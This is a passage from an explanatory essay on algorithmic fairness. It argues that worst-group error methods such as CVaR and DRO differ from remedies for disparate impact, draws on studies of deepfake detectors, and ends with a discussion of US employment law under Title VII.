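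One of the main arguments for targeting worst-group error instead of equality is that enforcing equality can cause levelling down, where performance falls for well-served groups without improving for disadvantaged ones. Barrainkua and colleagues note that this sometimes happens. They add that a classifier with the lowest achievable worst-group error is at least as good for every group as any classifier that equalises errors. For example, if an equalising classifier has an error rate of 20% in every group, the lowest achievable worst-group error is at most 20%, so the classifier that achieves it has an error rate of no more than 20% in any group.

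That argument applies to worst-group error, not to CVaR, which is only an upper bound on it. The argument also doesn't compare the classifier with ordinary training, under which the majority may have had an error rate of 5%. Raising the majority's error doesn't in itself reduce worst-group error, but it doesn't increase it either until the majority becomes the worst-off group.

Even training or tuning a classifier directly for the worst group can reduce accuracy for most groups on new data. Brown and Russell chose a separate decision threshold for each of 14 groups to maximise worst-group accuracy on validation data. With the Xception model, worst-group accuracy on the test data fell from 92.9% to 87.0%, and accuracy fell for 12 of the 14 groups. The thresholds for small groups probably overfitted the validation images.

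Ju and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, discarding training images until every group was the same size, and it failed in a similar way. The detector then flagged 51% of genuine images as fake, up from 22%, and the largest gap between groups defined by race and sex grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

MobileNetV3's small gaps on unseen forgeries are a less obvious case. Brown and Russell explain that when a detector can no longer tell real from fake, the groups' rates converge automatically. They therefore report accuracy next to every gap, along with the number of groups whose accuracy did not fall. The same two checks would show if a lender's approval rates were equal because it approved people almost at random.

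### Whether worst-case error is the right target

Li, Yao and colleagues, who helped develop these methods, do not present them as remedies for disparate impact. They state that worst-case fairness is distinct from disparate impact, which concerns decisions. They place worst-case fairness closer to work on regression and data compression, where fairness means similar errors across groups and there may be no favourable decision to allocate.

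Hashimoto and colleagues called their χ²-DRO method unsuitable for loans, criminality and admissions, and gave two reasons besides the mismatch between hidden minorities and demographic groups. First, they regard fairness as fundamentally a causal question, so a method that only reweights observed data can control limited aspects of it. In the example of the prejudiced managers, the data contain the ratings but not the reason for them. Second, because the method works for almost any prediction task, it has limited ability to enforce a particular fairness requirement as a constraint.

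Taturyan and colleagues object that the worst case may be unrelated to demographics. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the training data, and the modeller wants protection for every population in which the group's share is between 10% and 90%. A DRO set based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence then needs a radius of about 1.15. A set that large also contains distributions in which features and outcomes are related differently within each group, and the worst case can be one of these.

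The objection also applies to CVaR. Raising a group from 20% to 90% of the population multiplies its members' weight by 4.5, so CVaR covers this shift only if α is at most 22%. But at that α it also covers every other subgroup with 22% of the population, including one made up entirely of people the classifier got wrong. Taturyan and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only the groups' shares to change, which requires knowing each person's group.

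Defenders of error-based methods can reply that errors do harm whatever the selection rates are. A speech recogniser doesn't select people, for example, but one that fails on a minority accent leaves speakers with that accent worse off. Equal selection rates can also hide bad treatment, because a classifier can achieve them by choosing the qualified members of one group and the unqualified members of another, as Dentcheva and Tian recount from earlier work on individual fairness. In the opening example, the bank could approve the 60 qualified people in the first group and 60 unqualified people in the second. The selection ratio would be 1, but the second group's error rate would be 90%, which would show up in a measure of worst-group error.

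A further reply is that unlabelled groups have few other protections, because nobody can compute a selection ratio for a group without knowing its members. Barrainkua and colleagues point out that guessing people's group membership raises ethical and legal concerns, since it means building a classifier to predict sensitive information. They say their worst-case method is less directly linked to equal opportunity than to worst-group error, but they expect that improving the worst case will often affect true and false positive rates too.

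These replies justify using CVaR to look for badly served people, but they don't show that it reduces disparate impact. Where groups differ in their recorded qualifications, the arithmetic suggests the opposite. A lender or employer that has to control selection rates needs a method that acts on decisions, as well as group labels, at least for an audit.

### Disparate impact in US employment law

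Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still prohibits employment practices that cause a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, unless the employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability (Executive Order 14281). Neither that order nor the EEOC's planned withdrawal of its guidelines repeals the law, and workers can still sue.

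A low CVaR would not by itself rebut a claim that a hiring system has a disparate impact, because that claim concerns who gets selected. If the labels measure real job performance, low error could help the employer's defence as evidence that the system is job-related. It would help much less if the labels were past hiring decisions or managers' ratings. Even a job-related system can be unlawful if the employer refuses to adopt an available alternative that serves the same purpose with less disparate impact.
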